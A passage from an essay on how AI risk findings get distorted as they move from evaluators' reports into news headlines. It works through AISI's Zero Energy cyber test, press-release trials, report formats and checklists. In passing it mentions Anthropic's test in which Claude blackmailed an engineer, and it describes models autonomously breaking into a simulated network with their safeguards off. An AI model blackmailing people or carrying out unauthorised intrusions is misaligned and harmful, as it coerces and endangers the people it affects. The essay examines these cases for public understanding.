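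| Release with a statement about causation made the news | 53% against 56% | 66% against 52% |

In the intention-to-treat analysis, only the difference in headlines was statistically significant. That difference came entirely from the group that received both changes, where 62% of news headlines matched the evidence, compared with 49% in the group with only matched claims and 52% in the control group. An explicit statement may encourage headline writers to keep the cautious wording, but the trial was too small to test combinations properly, and the as-treated analysis did not show the same pattern.

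### Why the two analyses differ

The intention-to-treat analysis could hardly have shown a large effect, because the groups ended up with similar press releases. The researchers assigned 144 releases to receive suggestions for matching their claims to the evidence, but 55 already matched it and 30 made no causal claim. Press offices rejected the suggestions for another 24, so only 35 changed. Headlines matched the evidence in 76% of releases in the groups assigned these suggestions, compared with 70% in the other groups.

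Press offices had become more careful before the researchers suggested any changes. Knowing they were in a trial may have changed how they wrote, or they may have joined because they were already trying to improve.

The as-treated analysis compares releases whose wording actually differed, but it loses random assignment. Press officers decided on the final wording, and they may have kept strong headlines for the most exciting studies, which journalists would have exaggerated anyway. A causal effect is still plausible, because journalists work from press releases. Explicit statements about causation also appeared almost only in stories whose press release had one, which is hard to explain unless journalists took them from the release.

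A rough calculation suggests that the two analyses are compatible. About 40% of releases contained an explicit statement in the groups where the researchers suggested one, compared with 17% in the others, a gap of 23 percentage points. If including a statement in a release gives each story a 20% chance of repeating it, the gap in the news should be:

23 × 0.20 = 4.6 percentage points

The actual gap was 5 points. This fits a causal effect, although the intention-to-treat result was imprecise enough to fit no effect as well.

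### Headlines work better than separate caveats

A press office that wants cautious news coverage should put the caution in its release's headline and main claim. When a release's headline matched the evidence, 60% of news headlines did too, but 80% of stories left out a release's separate statement about causation. Cautious headlines also reach people who never read the story.

Those two figures overstate the contrast, because 32% of news headlines matched the evidence even when the release's headline didn't. Good wording was associated with a gain of 28 percentage points for headlines and 20 for explicit statements.

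Some other studies found that caveats in press releases reached news stories more often. In the 2016 study by Sumner and colleagues, 46% of stories included a caveat about causation when the release had one, compared with 10% when it didn't. *Influence of medical journal press releases on the quality of associated newspaper coverage* reports similar figures, 48% and 16%, for mentions of any study limitation. These studies counted a broader range of caveats than the trial did, which may explain the higher numbers. Even so, more than half of the stories left out caveats that were in the release. Most headlines about the blackmail test similarly left out conditions that Anthropic had published.

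Better press releases can only do so much. Bratton and colleagues found that the share of releases that overstated causation fell from 28% in early 2014 to 13% in early 2015, after Sumner's first study got a lot of attention. (The fall may have been chance, since the 2011 figure was 19%.) They estimated that about 70% of stories based on an overstated release repeat the overstatement, and that about 15% of stories based on a sober release add one. With those rates, the share of news with overstatements would be:

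- 2014: 0.70 × 28% + 0.15 × 72% = about 30%
- 2015: 0.70 × 13% + 0.15 × 87% = about 22%

Halving the overstatements in press releases would therefore reduce those in the news by only about a quarter. The measured news figures, 30% and 20%, were close to this, but the fall was not statistically significant.

### How AI announcements differ

University press offices compete for attention, which Sumner and colleagues partly blame for the exaggeration. But the offices don't have a developer's sales motive, and they usually aren't launching a product on the day of a press release. Even the offices that volunteered for the trial rejected about 40% of the suggestions for main claims, and a company with a model to sell might reject more.

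Serra-Garcia (2026), in *The Attention-Information Trade-Off*, tested how a commercial incentive, being paid for attention, affects writers. The experiment randomly assigned 149 freelance writers to different bonuses for summarising health and climate research. Some could earn $5 if a reader answered questions about the research correctly, and others if a reader clicked for more information or thought people would share the summary. Writers paid for attention did not make more false statements, but they left out more information, especially about the research methods.

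Readers who saw only the attention-seeking summaries scored 6 to 7 percentage points lower on questions about the research. These summaries got more clicks, and people who clicked learned more, but about three-quarters of readers never clicked. A writer with a commercial incentive could similarly omit the conditions of an AI test without writing anything false. However, the freelancers were not selling what they described, so the experiment covers only part of a developer's motive.

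AI findings also reach the public without going through a press release. The phrase "blew through", for instance, reached a headline from a post on X, so more careful wording in AISI's summary might not have kept it out. People also change findings when they post about them. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024) compares research papers with news stories and tweets about them. About 15% of the findings that the papers stated with certainty became uncertain, while 13% of uncertain findings became certain. Most findings became more general.

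In *No, issuing a press release is not a good way to get media coverage*, Binderkrantz, Jensen and colleagues rarely found a direct link between interest groups' press releases and news stories, whereas about half of the health releases made the news. A major AI developer can probably expect coverage of a new model however it words the press release, so it has even less reason than a university to fear that a caveat will reduce that coverage.

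The trial also dealt with a fairly simple distinction, since a headline writer can signal weak evidence of causation with the word "may". But no single word tells readers that a model's safeguards were off and that nobody was defending the network.

### No trial on AI risk disclosures

Adams's trial appears to have no published equivalent for AI risk disclosures. The closest experiments test readers rather than newsrooms. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) gave 235 people either a short card or a full report about an AI system and asked them to write an email supporting or opposing its use.

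Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, studied 815 Americans. Some read articles that described AI in human terms, such as "how they think", while others read the same articles without that language. The wording made little or no difference to their views on questions such as whether people might lose control of AI. Another group read articles warning of catastrophe, and their views changed substantially. The experiment lasted one session, so it can't show the effect of reading such language for years, and it did not test the effect of including caveats or omitting test conditions.

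Adams's trial would be difficult to repeat with AI findings. Its 312 press releases were too few to give a clear answer, and developers publish far fewer risk disclosures than universities publish health studies. A mock newsroom would be more practical. Researchers could give journalists different versions of one evaluator's summary, some with "safeguards off" in the headline and others with it only in the text, and compare the headlines the journalists write.

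## Which report formats survive selective quotation

Anyone can compare report formats without a mock newsroom by writing one finding in several formats, cutting each version as a hurried or partisan writer might, and checking which test conditions remain. AISI's December 1, 2026 report on OpenAI's Astra models suits this exercise because it includes both a dramatic result and a long list of conditions.

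### The Zero Energy result

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, the simulated company network in the test. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, helped review its security design. Both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

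Zorz reports that the models started with a connection to the network but no account on its Windows systems. They had to recover a scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research part of the network. To do this, they designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

Three of the conditions are especially important: the models' safeguards were off, there were no active defenders, and an error in the router's settings gave the models extra starting access. They could disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

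The setup error probably doesn't explain the whole result. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. These costs will go out of date quickly. The $168 paid for 73.1 million tokens at about $2.30 per million, so OpenAI could halve the cost of the attack by halving its prices, even if the model got no better at hacking.

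### What reached the headlines

Eleven web pages about the result, published between December 1 and 4, give a rough idea of what a casual reader would have learned. They are not a representative sample, and this check covers only their headlines and the short descriptions shown with them on the page or in search results.

Only two of the eleven stated there that the safeguards were off: Constantin's article for The Next Web and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). None mentioned the lack of active defenders or the setup error. Four gave the time of the fastest run, 5 hours and 18 minutes, usually rounded to five hours, but none gave the median.

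Engadget's headline focused on the fastest time (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). The News International's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra raises cyberattack fears after breaking UK security test* (2026) also put the cost of that run, about $50, under the headline.

Most people would draw the same conclusion from $50 as from $168, because both are trivial sums for a criminal. The difference in time matters more, because a five-hour attack could be over before staff arrive in the morning, while a 15-hour attack would probably run into the working day.

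There is also a good reason to publish the fastest time. An attacker could start 12 copies of the model at once and stop when the first one succeeded. The copies cost roughly $10 an hour each, so if the fastest took 5.3 hours again, the attacker would pay:

12 × 5.3 × $10 = about $640

Twelve simultaneous intruders might be easier to notice, but "five hours for $640" would describe that attack more fairly than "five hours for $50".

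EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) described 12 runs of one test as 12 tests, which makes the model's skill sound much broader. But its subheading was more informative than most because it included GPT-5.6 Sol's failure and explained that an unrelated technical problem had stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

Editors also chose different details to emphasize. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, had a subheading about the five hours and the lack of human help. CNA's 2026 story had the same headline, but its description highlighted the models' original security research.

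Writers with nothing to sell left out conditions too. The NCSC titled its blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and wrote in the subtitle that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The agency had helped review the network's design, so it presumably knew about the conditions. Its job is to get organisations to protect themselves, which gives it a reason to lead with the danger. The technology site KBY Technologies then repeated the agency's judgement in the headline of *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) and mentioned the test only below it.

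The fact that the models had beaten a test survived in the headline or description of every page except the NCSC's post. Even *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) included it, though its headline and description gave none of the three conditions. But many articles about Claude's blackmail made an invented situation sound real. This may be because nobody can report that a model beat a test without mentioning the test, whereas "AI blackmails engineer" is a complete story without one.

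### One finding in five formats

This suggests a condition is safer when it is part of the claim. Here is the Zero Energy result in five formats, starting with four pieces of text.

Bare headline:

> GPT-6.2 Astra beats UK's hardest hacking test in 12 out of 12 attempts

Paragraph with the caveats last:

> GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

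One sentence with the conditions inside the claim:

> GPT-6.2 Astra, with safeguards off and a head start from a setup error, broke into an unmonitored simulated company network in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168.

Summary that pairs each result with what it does not show:

> GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the simulated network in all 12 runs, but its safeguards were off, so the result may not apply to the public version. It needed no human help, but nobody was defending the network, so the test did not show that it could beat a security team. Its median cost was $168, but a setup error gave it a head start, so that figure does not show what a full attack would cost.

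The fifth format is a table whose rows are the same for every test, so that an evaluator has to fill in all of them:

| Required row | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in 12 of 12 runs |
| Earlier model | GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded |
| Median cost | $168 |
| Safeguards | Off |
| Active defenders | None |
| Errors in the setup | Better starting position than intended |

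Fitting the conditions into one sentence takes some care. The network had automatic protection software, so calling it "undefended" would be wrong, even though that word is clearer than "unmonitored".

### Four ways to cut them

Each version is then cut down to four separate excerpts: the first sentence, the sentence containing the largest number, the most alarming clause, and the most reassuring clause. Neither clause has words removed from the middle. In the table, each row counts as both a sentence and a clause.

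| Format | First sentence | Largest number | Most alarming clause | Most reassuring clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare headline | No conditions | No conditions | No conditions | Has none to quote |
| Caveats last | No conditions | No conditions | No conditions | Setup error, without the result |
| Conditions inside the claim | All three | All three | All three | All three, with the result |
| Required rows | No conditions | No conditions | No conditions | Setup error, without the result |
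| Result paired with its limit | Safeguards off | Setup error | No conditions | No conditions and no result |

This is a demonstration rather than an experiment. No readers or journalists took part, and the same author wrote the versions and chose the clauses. Different wording would change some cells. For example, if the paragraph's first sentence had ended with "with safeguards off", that condition would have survived two more cuts.

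The sentence with the conditions inside it survived selective quotation best, partly because it had only one clause, so there was no separate clause of conditions to drop. Someone could still replace the middle with an ellipsis, but that would at least show readers that something was missing, whereas a paraphrase could leave out the conditions without any sign of the omission.

At 30 words, it is also nearly three times as long as Engadget's headline, so a headline writer would have to rewrite it. It leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol's failure and gives the setup error as much weight as the missing safeguards, although nobody outside AISI can tell how much the error helped. Some readers might conclude that the models won only because of a mistake.

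The table with required rows did no better than the paragraph with its caveats last. Each row can stand alone, so it is easy to copy the result without the conditions. The table does help someone checking the story, who can find "Safeguards: off" or notice a row the evaluator left blank in seconds.

The paired summary protects against selective quotation of whole sentences, but not of clauses. Someone who wants to dismiss the finding could quote any of several clauses, such as "the result does not show what the public version would do". That clause is true, but on its own it sounds as if AISI had found nothing, when the model had won 12 times out of 12.

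An evaluator could reduce this problem by including limitations that make the result more worrying. For instance, Zorz reports that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A paired summary could add that the models worked alone, so the result does not show what a skilled criminal could do with one.

### Choosing which conditions to keep

None of the five versions is complete. The Windows protections that AISI turned off include Credential Guard, which makes stored login details harder to steal. The models' goal was to recover a password in scrambled form, so turning off Credential Guard might have helped them as much as the router mistake did. The computers also had none of the security updates released since September, though many real companies are at least that far behind.

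An evaluator cannot fit every test condition into one readable sentence, so they have to choose the ones that would most change what people do. For the public, that is probably the tested model's safeguards, because the model anyone can use has different ones. A company deciding whether to hire night staff would learn more from knowing that the test had no defenders.

A headline has room for one condition at most:

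> AI with safeguards off beats UK's hardest hacking test

That headline has nine words, two fewer than Engadget's. News editors may be reluctant to leave out the model's name and the five hours, as it does. AISI could make this easier by using a similar headline for its own summary. AISI's title states only that the two models "solve Zero Energy", though the warning about safeguards follows soon after in the introduction. The trial with British press offices also suggests that caution in a headline is more likely to reach the news than a separate caveat.

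The abstract of AISI's technical report is closer to the paired format. It has only two sentences, and the second is a warning that the results do not reflect public use. But it doesn't mention the defenders or the setup error, so someone who read just the abstract would learn only one of the three conditions.

Thesis9 came closest to a full paired summary. Its article answers the question in its headline with "Yes, in a test setting", gives all three conditions in the opening paragraph, and explains there that the result does not show that anyone could use the public version to break into a real company. But the only time and cost in that paragraph are those of the fastest run, so the article carefully avoids one kind of distortion and still repeats another.

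### Drug facts boxes

Medical researchers have tested the drug facts box on readers. It is a short table in a fixed format, modelled on food nutrition labels, that shows how many people benefited or had side effects with a drug and without it.

Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch (2009) ran two randomised trials for *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms*. Some participants saw real prescription drug advertisements, each with its dense page of small print. Others saw the same advertisements with a facts box in place of the small print.

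In the first trial, 68% of people with the box correctly chose the better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of people without it. In the second, 72% of people with the box could correctly state how much a cholesterol drug reduced their risk, compared with 9% without it. Most people without the box overestimated the drug's benefit, many by a factor of ten or more.

These effects are large, and participants still saw the advertisement. But the researchers gave them the whole box, so the trials don't show what happens when a journalist copies only one line from it, which is how the table of required rows failed.

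Facts boxes have a feature that might help with that too. Each row compares people who took the drug with people who didn't, so a single row still carries some context. An AI evaluator could copy this by putting the conditions in the name of each row:

| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins with safeguards off and no active defenders | 12 of 12 runs | None |
| Break-ins with safeguards on | No result | No result |
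| Break-ins with active defenders | No result | No result |

Anyone who copied the first row would also copy two of the conditions. The empty rows would make it harder to present an untested question as a reassuring result, as Help Net Security did with Mythos Preview in April. Nobody has tested this design on readers.

Shorter and clearer formats don't always work. In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016), Ben-Shahar and Chilton asked people to share sensitive information about their sex lives and showed them different versions of a privacy notice. Some versions followed the usual advice on clear presentation, and one resembled a warning label. The simpler versions made little or no difference to what people understood or how much they revealed.

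People choosing a drug may read a box to find out whether the drug works, while people filling in a form mostly want to get past the privacy notice. News readers could resemble either group. A journalist or security manager looking for a particular fact has more reason to read a table than someone scrolling headlines.

### Checklists for evaluators

STREAM is a proposed checklist of 28 criteria for model reports, and so far it concentrates on tests about chemical and biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it after consulting 23 experts, some from AI companies.

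The criteria cover the whole course of a test, from the danger it is meant to measure to the conclusion the developer drew. For example, a developer should state which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were active and how many times it ran the test. It should report how uncertain the score is and how people or other AI models did on the same questions. It should also say what results would have changed its conclusion, which makes a bad score harder to explain away.

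STREAM would have required AISI to disclose that the safeguards were off, which AISI did anyway. But the standard was written for question-and-answer tests and has no obvious place to report whether active defenders were present, which a version for cyber tests would need.

A checklist like this mainly prevents the original document from omitting conditions. It would have helped with Mythos Preview, because Anthropic initially published no figure for how many of the model's reported flaws were false alarms. It would have helped much less with the blackmail test, because Anthropic had already published the main conditions.

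Medicine has longer experience with checklists. Many journals endorse CONSORT, a list of what a report on a clinical trial should contain. A Cochrane review by Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), *Consolidated standards of reporting trials (CONSORT) and the completeness of reporting of randomised controlled trials*, found that reports in those journals were generally more complete than others, although many still left out important details. Better journals may also be more likely to endorse the list, which could explain part of the difference.

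Developers can also fill in a required row too vaguely to inform readers. "Safeguards: reduced" could mean anything from one missing filter to no filters at all. Anthropic's inconsistent wording about Mythos 5.1's safeguards shows that this worry is realistic. Fixed choices such as "on as sold", "partly off" and "all off" would leave less room for vagueness.

Specific answers are also easier to use against a company under a law such as SB 53, because it would be simpler to show that "all off" was false than to show that a paragraph was misleading. This legal risk could make companies prefer vague entries.

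Some information is too dangerous to publish in a required row. Zero Energy is a fictional company, but it ran real Windows systems, so a full account of the models' new techniques might help someone attack a real one. Disclosing most of the demonstration's conditions is harmless by comparison. Knowing that the safeguards were off or that the median cost was $168 would not help an attacker. Evaluators can therefore often publish what readers need to interpret a result without revealing how the model achieved it.

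### Independent publication

A checklist leaves the developer in charge of the report. An outside organisation could also publish its own account, which readers who doubt the developer could compare with the developer's report.

METR has assessed Anthropic under terms that let the company redact certain kinds of information but not veto the conclusions. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on November 5, 2026, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on tasks with clearly defined goals about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

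METR found that Anthropic's August risk report understated this acceleration. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this on their own, because the evidence was inside the company. No report format would have corrected the error either, since even a complete table can contain an estimate that is too low.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable if faster progress is dangerous. But a company simply protecting trade secrets from competitors would also want these redactions, and the public cannot tell how much each reason contributed.

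Journalists who quote selectively usually keep the result and drop the conditions. Anthropic's redactions had almost the opposite effect. They left in METR's conclusion and its criticism of the company, but removed much of the support for both. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, which is still better than having only Anthropic's word, because METR published a finding that Anthropic had reason to dislike.

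However, METR depends on developers for access, and a company could invite a friendlier evaluator next time. Legally guaranteed access would reduce the pressure to be lenient more than a company's promise not to veto the conclusions.

METR's independence also doesn't protect its findings from selective quotation. "Twice as fast" is the obvious phrase to quote, and without the rest of the sentence it could mean that Anthropic's researchers were working at double speed or that its models had become twice as capable. METR could guard against this by keeping "on well-specified tasks" next to the number wherever it appears.

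Redactions could follow a similar rule. A short note beside each one could list the kind of evidence removed, the company's reason for removing it, and whether that evidence strengthened or weakened the evaluator's conclusion. Readers could then tell whether the published evidence makes the conclusion look better supported than it is, without learning the company's secrets.
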